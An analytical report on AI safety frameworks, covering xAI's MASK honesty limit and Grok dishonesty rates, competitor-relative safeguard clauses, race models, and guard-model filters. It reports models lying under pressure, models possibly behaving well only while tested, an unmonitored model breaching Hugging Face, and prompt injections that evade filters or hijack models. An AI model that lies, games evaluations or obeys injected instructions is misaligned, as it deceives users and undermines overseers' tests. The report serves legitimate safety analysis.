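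Nobody outside xAI can check the weapons limit directly, because the benchmark questions are private. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) has the nearest published figures. A filter screening users' questions missed 3% of those on restricted biology and almost none on restricted chemistry. When testers added a prompt injection, text meant to trick the filter, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions. The model itself may have refused some of what got through, so these figures don't prove that xAI exceeded its limit. But the filter missed so many more questions under attack that it matters whether the limit covers people who try to get round it, and the framework didn't specify this.

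### How MASK works

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) aims to separate a model's honesty from its accuracy. A model is inaccurate if it sincerely gives a wrong answer, but it lies if it gives an answer that contradicts what it "believes", meaning the answer it consistently gives under neutral questioning.

Testers first put the model in a situation that favours a lie. Then they ask it separately about the same fact, without the pressure, to find out what it believes, and compare the two answers.

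Suppose testers tell a model to act as a tobacco company's press officer, and a journalist asks it whether smoking causes lung cancer. The answer counts as a lie if the model answers no in that role but reliably answers yes when asked neutrally. An evasive answer doesn't count as a lie, and neither does a denial from a model whose neutral answers keep changing. The dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the number of all questions, so evasive or inconsistent models can get quite good scores.

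*A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, an Effective Altruism Forum post introducing MASK, describes tests of 30 widely used models. A companion post, *The MASK Benchmark*, reports that models lied between 20% and 60% of the time under pressure. So xAI's limit was near the top of the range for existing models, and most of them could have passed without special effort.

### What a MASK score shows about loss of control

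Honesty does matter for control, because developers increasingly learn what a model is doing by asking it, and a model that misreports facts under light pressure may also misreport its own actions.

But MASK mostly measures whether a model will go along with someone who wants a falsehood. In the tobacco example, the model lies because its instructions suggest it should. The danger in loss of control is nearly the opposite, that a model pursues aims nobody gave it and hides them from its developers. Such a model could do very well on MASK, since it would have no reason to lie about cigarettes. It might also recognise the test and behave well only while being tested, as xAI acknowledged in its framework. A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, concluded that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That slightly overstates the case, but a good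 score is weak evidence that a model is controllable.

xAI's own experiments point the same way. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes what happened when the company added a few sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, telling the model to be truthful. With reasoning switched on, the dishonesty rate fell from 47% to 21%. A few sentences that someone can delete can hardly have halved the risk of losing control of the model.

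### What the model cards reported

The table gives the main MASK results that xAI published.

| Model | Date of card | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | MASK | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | MASK | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% |
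| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.9% |

The second model on the list was already far over the limit when xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), six days after the framework. xAI reasoned that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. Yet it explained in the same card that it had run the tests because people could use the model for general chat. A coding model also runs programs and changes files on real computers, which makes it a more plausible source of a loss-of-control accident than an ordinary chatbot.

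In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Drew reported the result as a violation of xAI's policy. The framework might have allowed the release anyway, because it called it "conceivable" that the benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. That clause is broad enough to excuse almost any result, but xAI did not invoke it in the model card.

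Grok 4 Fast was also over the limit when it answered without reasoning, and the honesty instruction would have brought it down only to 54%. xAI had written in its framework that it uses the system prompt to tell its models not to deceive users. In the Grok 4 Fast card, xAI stated that it had implemented this measure but also admitted that the deployed system prompt had no such instruction. It recommended that developers who particularly needed truthfulness add one. This small instance of decoupling is visible only because xAI documented it.

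Grok 4.1 barely passed, with a measured rate of 49% on 1,000 questions. The margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the result does not establish that the true rate was below half. xAI also disclosed in that card that its earlier refusal tests had accidentally covered only English prompts, although it had described them as covering six languages.

The big improvement came in 2026, partly because xAI changed the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) used a "modified version" of MASK. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* used MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count answers as lies when the model is obviously playing a role. This is a reasonable correction, since playing a liar isn't the same as lying. But xAI published no score for Grok 4.5 on the original test, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from a more honest model and how much from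 more lenient scoring. By then the company was treating the score as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

### Safety scores that rise with capability

MASK belongs to a longer argument about whether safety benchmarks measure safety at all. Ren and colleagues had made the main statistical case in 2024 in a study called, like Scholl's post, *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put every test on a common scale. From these they calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models:

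capability score of a model = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here each *z* is the model's standardised result on one test and each *w* is that test's weight. This single number captured about three quarters of the variation. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability.

Scores on safety benchmarks often closely tracked general capability. More capable models generally scored better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and on ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A company could therefore train a larger model with no safety work and report the higher scores as progress on safety. But resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) had little connection with capability, and more capable models had more knowledge useful for weapons.

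A safety property can still be valuable despite a correlation like this. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. But because of the correlation, the developer deserves no separate credit for safety.

The models in that study are long obsolete, and researchers have since designed tests with the problem in mind. One of these is MASK, which has the same lead author and found that more capable models were not necessarily more honest. (Dan Hendrycks, the advocate of X-Risk Sheets, worked on both studies and advised xAI when it launched.) Grok's early results fit MASK's finding, because Grok 4.1 did about as well as Grok 4 on most capability tests and slightly worse on MASK.

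The old problem partly returned with Grok 4.20. xAI suggested that the model might be more honest because it had become better at following instructions, a general capability. The same improvement also made it more likely to follow harmful instructions. When a system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of test scenarios, compared with 16% for Grok 4. Instructions hidden in material that the model was reading hijacked it 33% of the time, up from 2% for Grok 4, though xAI may not have tested the two models under identical conditions. No numerical limit applied to either result. xAI concluded that, with safeguards, the new model did not pose significantly more risk than earlier ones.

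### Grok's incidents and the framework's scope

Grok's best-known failures had little to do with either limit. In May 2025 Grok began posting about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. In July Grok posted praise of Hitler and antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and removed the instructions it blamed, which it said had been active for about 16 hours. In late 2025 and early 2026, users got Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and X restricted the editing of images of real people.

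Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested Grok's app, website and account on X. In January it rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" and criticised its age checks and content moderation. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (Singh, 2026) reported on 1 December that the state had filed a lawsuit alleging that Grok had made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that staff warnings were ignored. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, had sued in June, saying the company fired him for raising safety concerns. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, adds that he was particularly worried about discrimination and about information on weapons of mass destruction. The claims in both lawsuits remain allegations.

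The framework covered almost none of these harms. Its specific measures against misuse focused on weapons and on attacks that could kill dozens of people or more. A section on "societal risks" dealt mainly with transparency and information security, and set no limits on hate speech or sexual images. Other companies' frameworks are similarly narrow, and California's law requires little more.

In its 2025 model cards, xAI reported that Grok refused nearly all requests related to a set of serious crimes, including making child sexual abuse material. But the tests covered the chatbot's replies, and none of the cards included a test of image generation or editing. Someone who read "refuses almost all harmful requests" in the Grok 4.1 card in November 2025 would have had no warning of what happened on X a few weeks later. This was clearly false assurance, even if every published figure was accurate.

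The incidents bear on the framework because xAI relied on instructions to control its models after twice failing to keep such instructions under control. The company traced the failures of May and July 2025 to faulty instructions given to Grok. In August, the *Grok 4 Model Card* (xAI, 2025) named instructions in the system prompt as xAI's primary safeguard against deception and similar tendencies.

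### The value of a published number

The framework still has some merit. Before 2025 xAI had no such document, and xAI has said that earlier versions of Grok would help with serious crimes. By August it had added refusal training and filters for biological and chemical weapons. SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and others helped it develop the list of what to filter. These safeguards probably reduced actual risk somewhat, though xAI could have added them without publishing a framework.

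The company also borrowed useful methods from its competitors, including a sycophancy test from Anthropic and a persuasion test from OpenAI. For Grok 4.20 it built an automated audit on Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing how models behave in elaborate scenarios. xAI published the unflattering 32% figure from that audit and gave outside evaluators early access to the model. A few months later, the Grok 4.5 card included separate results for child safety and self-harm. These changes give some support to the hope that a developer that starts with poor tests will move on to better ones.

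The limit of 1 in 2 was lax, but anyone could see that. Critics needed only the framework and a model card to show that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded it. Several companies with better reputations gave no figure that outsiders could check like this. Publishing the number doesn't seem to have made specialists think xAI was safer, and may have made them think it was less safe. The framework could still reassure people who only asked whether xAI had one. There is no public sign that the MASK limit ever stopped a release.

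In the June 2026 version, xAI now promises to assess each frontier model fully at least once a year and to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The Future of Life Institute had criticized the company for having no procedure that linked a crossed threshold to a release decision, and the new version supplies one, at least on paper. It also adds harmful manipulation as a main category of risk, following the European Code of Practice. But it does not mention MASK or set a numerical limit for any risk.

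xAI may simply have reorganised the document to fit the European rules. It also had a legal reason to drop the numbers, because under SB 53 a model that exceeded a published limit could now lead to a fine. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published that August, the company wrote that the model was below the framework's safety thresholds for biological and chemical knowledge. The published framework does not give those thresholds, so readers cannot repeat the comparison that exposed Grok Code Fast 1.

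## Clauses that allow weaker safeguards when a rival has them

xAI's lax limits matter to more people than Grok's users. Several competitors have reserved the right to weaken their own safeguards if another developer releases a similarly capable model with less protection, so one careless developer could make the others less careful too.

These companies reason in terms of marginal risk, with a rival's model as the baseline. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, the argument goes, strict safeguards on a second model cost money and protect nobody. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found this comparison in at least six of the thirteen frameworks then published: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. (Microsoft and Amazon only implied it,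 by comparing their models with tools that are already available.)

Regulators in other industries seldom accept a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason for a company to relax its own. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it reduce safety because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest precedent they found is biosecurity research, where a laboratory adds relatively little risk by working with a virus that several others already hold, but those laboratories work under strict supervision.

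### The clauses of three developers

Anthropic's clause originally covered only emergencies. In 2023 the company wrote that it might loosen its restrictions if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and then only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it set a much lower bar, saying it might weaken its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised that if it did weaken its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

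OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, with stricter conditions. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to rigorously confirm that a rival has such a model without comparable safeguards, and to judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim. The clause partly undoes the advantage of OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline, because a rival's release can change what OpenAI has to do about a dangerous model, even though it cannot change whether the model counts as dangerous.

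Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower clause that lets it reduce the security around a model if publicly available models with weaker security have similar capabilities. The narrower clause is easier to defend because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equivalent is free to download. The European Code of Practice also seems to permit comparison with open-weight models when a company decides how to protect its weights, but it is less clear about other safeguards.

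OpenAI's clause still appears to be in force. The company announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but in September it was still classifying a new model under the existing thresholds, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute counted Google DeepMind among the companies that had weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

### Anthropic's changed pause commitment

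Anthropic made the biggest change. It used to describe its framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell short. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, does not include this commitment.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

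Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old commitment was always conditional. Anthropic promised strong future safeguards, but a footnote allowed it to lower them if rivals fell short. Under the new version, it promises weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic once committed to protecting model weights against theft by governments, but now recommends this to the whole industry instead. It did not lower any safeguard already in place.

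Some of the new promises apply only to models that could roughly double the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its protection matches theirs. More generally, if one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

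Requiring evidence about *all* competitors gives a single careless competitor a lot of influence. If four of five leading developers are careful and the fifth is not, Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it is well ahead. A careless developer far behind the leaders does not have this effect.

If Anthropic goes ahead with a model largely because its marginal risk is low, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the accompanying risk report. The company has also promised to say so when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms.

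In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to admit that it wouldn't than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. The old rules had also discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

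They still feared that other companies would copy Anthropic in weakening their promises but would not adopt the regular risk reports it introduced to compensate.

The change probably left fewer people falsely believing that a pause was guaranteed. It also made a dangerous release less embarrassing for Anthropic, which matters if fear of embarrassment was the main thing holding the company to its promise.

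Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since slowed down without waiting for their competitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and an indefinite hold on the company's largest planned run. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei might extend the six-week delay in January if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But a delay of a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause that Anthropic decided it could not promise, so it is weak evidence of what either company would do if a rival were pulling far ahead.

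### Judging a rival's model and safeguards

Before a company relaxes a safeguard under one of these clauses, it has to judge how capable the rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and how relaxing its own safeguard would affect total risk. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks did not explain how companies would make any of these judgments.

Companies struggle to judge the capability of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. In 2026, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An outsider often has only a rival's announcements and test results,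 which may overstate its capability, although competitors sometimes test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. A company that overestimates its rival may relax its safeguards without good reason. It may also put too much effort into catching up, a danger that *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes in races for risky technology.

Safeguards are even harder to see from outside. Most signatories of the White House commitments scored zero for protecting model weights. A competitor cannot tell from their public documents whether a company has no protection or keeps its protection secret. Two companies may also achieve equal protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

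How these clauses affect total risk depends partly on words that nobody has defined. Anthropic's old clause relied on the added risk being "small", and OpenAI's requires that relaxing a safeguard not "meaningfully" increase overall risk.

Overestimating a rival's model or underestimating the rival's safeguards leads a company to relax its own, which is also the cheaper choice. If a company got each of the three judgements right 80% of the time, which may be generous, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time.

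### Harms that grow with the number of users

Even a company that knows everything about its rival can get the third judgement wrong. Suppose developer A has 100 million users and causes one serious harm per million users each year. Developer B is less careful. It has 10 million users and causes five serious harms per million each year. The table shows the yearly harm in four cases.

| Case | Harms from A | Harms from B | Total |
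|---|---|---|---|
| Neither changes its safeguards | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| A relaxes to four per million | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| B improves to two per million | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| B only seems to improve, and 20 million users move from A to B | 80 | 150 | 230 |

If A relaxes to four per million, it is still safer than B, but total harm triples. Of OpenAI's two conditions, A would then meet the one about staying more protective than the rival but clearly fail the one about overall risk.

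A might reply that strict safeguards annoy users and drive them to B. In this example, keeping the safeguards would do less harm than relaxing them unless at least 75 million of A's 100 million users moved to B.

Harms of this kind include bad medical advice, help with suicide, and the mental health crises sometimes called "AI psychosis". They come from ordinary use, so they grow with the number of users.

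The risk of deliberate misuse, such as making a biological weapon, depends much less on how many people use a model. If A relaxes its safeguards, this adds no risk as long as the would-be attacker knows about B's model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions usually hold. An attacker may have heard only of the more famous model, or may find an open-weight model hard to run. Two models with different strengths can also be more dangerous together than either is alone.

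The risk of losing control of a model depends more on how many developers run dangerous models than on how many people use them. If each such model independently has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2% with two models and almost 10% with ten. B's recklessness doesn't justify weaker safeguards at A here, because A's risk adds to B's. Escaped models might also interact, which could make matters worse.

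Courts may reject the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway, even when it is true. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who breathed asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without its asbestos, but some courts would still hold every mine liable.

### Sudden and gradual erosion

Clauses that refer to competitors can also lower standards across the industry, and could do so suddenly. If five developers have such clauses and a sixth releases a powerful model with few safeguards, all five can weaken their own safeguards at once and cite the sixth as the reason. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would limit the decline, but the limit would depend on how weak the least careful developer's safeguards were.

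Standards could also slip gradually, through decisions that each seem harmless. Ten successive 10% increases in risk would multiply it by 2.6. A company that compared its latest model with models from a fixed year would notice the drift, but one that compared it with rivals' latest models might not, because those would have become riskier too. Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold is especially vulnerable, because once two models can do the same thing, neither strictly meets the threshold.

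A sudden collapse of safeguards would probably alarm the public, so perceived risk would rise along with actual risk and people might demand regulation. Gradual weakening is more likely to hide the risk, at least until an accident draws attention to it.

### Real and paper safeguards at the less careful developer

If B adopts safeguards that work, it can prevent harms by A as well as its own. Improving from five harms per million to two prevents 30 harms directly. It also removes A's excuse for relaxing to four per million, which would have caused another 300.

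If B's safeguards exist only on paper, they can still do some good, because A will keep its own if it believes B's are real. But users who believe this may be worse off. In the last row of the table, 20 million people move to B because they think it has become as safe as A, and total harm rises from 150 to 230.

The accidental benefit may not last, because A has a commercial reason to investigate B's claims and could relax its own safeguards once it finds that the claims are false. It might then distrust other developers whose safeguards are real. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about them, so a published framework alone should not trigger it. A developer that wants its rivals to stay careful has to let them, or someone they trust, check that its safeguards work.

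### Whether careful developers fall behind

Some advocates of AI regulation make a more pessimistic argument, that safety research without regulation may hand the lead to reckless developers. It rests on four premises:

- Developers with more capable AI improve it faster.
- Careful developers improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
- Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
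- Without strong work on policy, careful developers adopt more new safeguards than reckless ones do.

If all this is true, each new safeguard slows down the developers who take it seriously. Reckless developers move ahead, attract more investment, and use their better models to build the next ones.

The premise that caution slows developers down is probably the weakest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had the best safety grades in 2026 and were also among the leaders in capability. This does not prove that caution causes no delay, because rich companies can afford both. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. If all of a developer's work needed that much extra computing power, a year's work would take more than 14 months, but only some of it does, so the real delay is shorter. Williams and colleagues add that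 a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that early precautions can prepare a company for later laws.

The premise about uneven adoption is more plausible, but it fits some research much better than others. A study showing that models need another resource-intensive test burdens whoever runs the test. A study that reduces the resources an existing safeguard needs has the opposite effect. If the overhead of monitoring fell from 20% to 5%, OpenAI could work faster, while a developer that did no monitoring would save nothing and have less reason to go on without it. Reckless developers do adopt methods that take few resources, as xAI did when it borrowed tests from Anthropic and OpenAI.

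Whether leaders pull away from their rivals is also uncertain. The developer with the best model gains the most from using AI to build better AI, but followers can copy published methods and hire the leader's staff. The argument also assumes that no government enforces safety rules, which is no longer quite true in California or the European Union, although enforcement has been slow.

Even so, the leading companies accept part of the argument. OpenAI has proposed shared checks partly because a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

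### When a safer technology fails to lower risk

Stafford and colleagues used a mathematical model to examine whether making a risky technology safer always reduces the chance of disaster in a race.

Two states compete to deploy a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every round each has the same chance of moving up a level. A state can wait or deploy the most capable version it knows how to build. At level 2 it can also choose a less capable version that it understands better. Deploying the most capable version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1, where *e* measures the enmity between the states. Because *e* lies between 0 and 1, both would rather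 lose than suffer a disaster.

In one of their examples, *e* is 0.3 and one state is at level 2 while the other is at level 1. Suppose that the most capable version has a 25% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. Both states then wait, and if the laggard catches up they deploy only the safer version. On the example's other figures, the race ends in disaster about 4% of the time. Now suppose that engineers reduce the 25% to 16%. Both states find it worthwhile to deploy their most capable versions immediately, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17%. (Where several outcomes are stable, the model assumes that the states settle on the safest.)

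Further improvements do lower the risk, because the states are already deploying their riskiest versions and cannot respond by taking more risk. But even if engineers cut the 16% to 6%, the race would end in disaster about 6% of the time, which is still worse than when both states waited. Improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states are then taking large risks anyway.

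The model in Modeling Cooperation's web app leads to a similar conclusion about companies. Beyond some point, higher performance becomes too expensive to be practical. Careless companies already operate near that point, so when their technology becomes safer, they cannot easily use the gain to take more risk. Somewhat careful companies have more room to raise performance, and may use up much of the gain that way. Total risk rises in this model only under quite restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers that outcome highly unlikely in practice, so the more realistic worry is that safer technology will reduce risk less than expected.

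This is fairly encouraging for spreading safeguards to less careful developers, because they have little caution to lose. Unfortunately, if adoption is as uneven as the pessimistic argument assumes, these developers are also the least likely to adopt a safeguard voluntarily.

Stafford and colleagues could not test whether caution makes a developer fall behind, because they gave both sides the same rate of progress regardless of how careful each side was. They also assumed that each side knows exactly how advanced the other is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for uncertainty about how advanced the other side is, and found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

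In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a competitor far behind gives up, but one only slightly behind may gamble on deploying early if losing would be costly and its weaker technology still has a decent chance of winning. A careful developer that fell behind might therefore start cutting corners long before it was out of the race, and a clause allowing weaker safeguards would make that easier.

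## Free guard models and safety toolkits

Less careful developers are most likely to adopt safeguards that cost little, and few cost less than guard models, which Meta, Google, Alibaba, IBM and OpenAI all release for free. A small company that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model can download a guard model and run it the same day, but a working filter requires more than the download.

### How a guard model works

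Meta released an early example, Llama Guard, in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe a fairly small language model that Meta retrained to judge conversations. A full set-up has five steps:

1. The developer supplies a written policy, which lists categories of forbidden content and explains what is safe and unsafe in each.
2. When a user sends a message, the guard reads it alongside the policy and answers "safe" or "unsafe". If the message is unsafe, the guard also names the category.
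3. If the message passes, the chatbot writes an answer, and the guard judges that too.
4. Each verdict comes with a score, the probability that the guard gave to "unsafe". The developer picks a threshold, often 0.5, and any score above it counts as a flag.
5. The developer's software blocks the flagged text, logs it for a person to read, or lets it pass.

The guard model checks questions and answers separately because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In Meta's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which the policy allows, and the chatbot breaks the policy by suggesting stealing one from a zoo.

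The guard does the second and third steps and produces the score. Everything else is up to the developer. When OpenAI announced a free guard in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it left developers to decide "how, if at all," to use the guard's conclusions. A developer can therefore truthfully tell customers that it runs a guard model even if it only logs the flags and never reads them.

### What the guards cover

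Llama Guard's original policy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled drugs, suicide and self-harm, and planning other crimes. It had none for privacy, copyright or false information. Of the 13,997 prompts that Meta's testers labelled to train and test the guard, 3,915 concerned criminal planning and only 89 concerned suicide or self-harm. Meta described the categories as a sample that developers could replace with their own.

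The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's guard, which has nine categories, including personal information, copyright and political falsehoods. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a third label, "controversial", for content that some applications would allow. Strict mode treats this content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. One version checks an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, but 13 of them make up about 95% of its training data.

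*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) notes that IBM's Granite Guardian checks prompts and answers for risks listed in the AI Risk Atlas, the company's own catalogue. Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's guard model, can check images as well as text.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has no fixed categories. Developers write their own policy, and the model reasons about whether a piece of text breaks it. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating. It handles only text, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*. OpenAI acknowledges that it is slow, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform it. In one test, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. The larger version scored 46.3%, against 43.2% for GPT-5, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases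 Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

OpenAI worked on the release with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a $27 million non-profit it had formed with Google, Discord and Roblox in February 2025. ROOST aims to give smaller platforms shared moderation software, policy templates and test data. Its *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* also announced an open forum for people who use open models to protect online spaces. These resources could help a lot, because a guard that accepts any policy is useful only to someone who can write a good one.

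OpenAI uses its guard as one part of a much larger safety system. For topics such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant conversations, and an internal version of the guard then examines them. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the company's total computing power. A small developer gets the guard for free but has to pay for the computing power to run it.

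Guard models also differ in what they flag as unsafe. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three on the same 257,210 sentences, and the number flagged ranged from 3,921 to 10,800.

Guard models tend to do worse on rules unlike those they were trained on. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of malicious instructions planted in material that an AI agent was reading. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested filters on requests that broke professional rules for American lawyers. LLM Guard caught between 40% and 47% of them, depending on the rulebook, and Amazon's commercial filter caught at most 30%.

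Giving the guard a new policy doesn't necessarily solve this. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) replaced Llama Guard's categories with the rules of the social network Bluesky. The guard improved but still did worse than the general-purpose model Meta had built it from.

### Tests on plain and unfamiliar prompts

Alibaba reported an average F1 score of 90.0 for its largest guard on seven sets of English prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are right, and the maximum is 100. But for each set, Alibaba used the better of the guard's strict-mode and loose-mode scores, whereas a developer must choose a mode before the prompts arrive. In either mode alone, the guard averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival called PolyGuard.

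*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is a more independent comparison of 33 filters from 17 developers, since none of the three researchers sells guards. They tested the filters on 1,100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones. They wrote some of the prompts, took others from published collections, and generated the rest with a language model. Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and Granite Guardian 3.3 caught 93.1%, and both wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless ones. The best general-purpose models were about as accurate but slower.

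These results are good, and much better than those in the project's previous study, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), which concluded that none of five marketed filters was fit for high-stakes use. But the prompts were easy, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases and did not test real traffic. They also gave oddly worded but harmless requests to five detectors that specialise in spotting manipulation. The median detector flagged 50.4% of these requests, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose models.

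A high score can also reflect familiarity with the test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten public guards on published prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite Guardian 3.2's fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. The study is weak evidence because its prompt counts do not add up and the new prompts were also subtler, which could also explain the drop.

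The subtlety of the prompts may well have mattered more than their novelty. BELLS-O includes about 300 harmful prompts written for it in plain wording. Qwen3Guard caught more than 80% of these, even assuming that every harmful prompt it missed was among them.

A guard may also get credit for refusals the chatbot made on its own. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted these refusals separately from the guard's blocks. The guard's share of the total ranged from 0% to 99% across three settings that would look identical in a table of results.

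### Performance across languages

The main comparisons across languages are less independent because they come from teams presenting their own guards. *SEALGuard* (2025) tested Llama Guard on 80,601 harmful prompts in English and nine South-East Asian languages. Llama Guard stopped 58.8% of the English prompts and 49.6% of the others. *CultureGuard* (2025) compared two guards built on the same model. The one trained in English averaged 64.2 across languages, and the one trained in several languages averaged 81.7.

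*OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives F1 scores for judging chatbots' answers, some of which appear below.

| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | Average, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 78.4 | 76.6 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 76.9 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 69.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 74.5 | 70.8 | 44.4 | 63.5 |
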